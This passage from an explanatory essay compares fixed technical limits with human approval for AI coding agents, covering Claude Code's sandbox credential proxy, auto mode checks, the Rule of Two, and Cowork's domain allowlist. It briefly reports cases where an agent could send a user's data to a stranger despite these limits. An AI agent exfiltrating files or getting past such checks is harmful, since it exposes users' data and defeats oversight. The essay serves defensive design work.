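Checking the account as well as the address is practical in at least some cases. In Claude Code's web version, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for Git, which developers use to track changes to code. A proxy outside the sandbox checks this credential and the destination before it adds the real credential. Auto mode now also checks whether a code upload would go to a public, private or trusted location. A similar check on ordinary file uploads would have to identify the account behind the key.

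The Rule of Two depends on the developer correctly counting the agent's risky properties. Rehberger's report showed that code which could contact only package managers and Anthropic could still send data to a stranger, though a developer could reasonably have believed otherwise before the report.

### Which should come first?

People who want human approval as the final check can point out that only the user knows whether the auditor should receive a particular file. Auto mode's misses are mostly about whether the user consented, which the user can often settle in a few seconds. The poor results in experiments may also be due more to the prompts than to the people. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw the user's instructions and a full log approved about 40% fewer unsafe requests than those who saw only a short description. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often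 than individual commands. On this view, developers should try asking fewer and better questions before they conclude that people can't answer them.

Anthropic's engineers argue for setting fixed limits before relying on human review. A limit works the same on the five-hundredth request as on the first, and it still holds when an attacker has deceived the user. It also makes human review more useful, because people get fewer questions and can give each one more attention. The main objection is that a badly chosen limit fails every time. Cowork's list of allowed domains would have let through a thousand stolen files as readily as one, whereas one of a thousand users might have noticed the theft.

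The evidence supports fixed limits wherever the right answer never changes, as with an API key that came from a supplier's PDF. A person has to decide whether the auditor may see a client's raw invoices, because the answer depends on the job. For the most serious of these decisions, such as sending out a client's whole payroll, the firm could ask a second employee, who may be quicker to question the request because they didn't type it.
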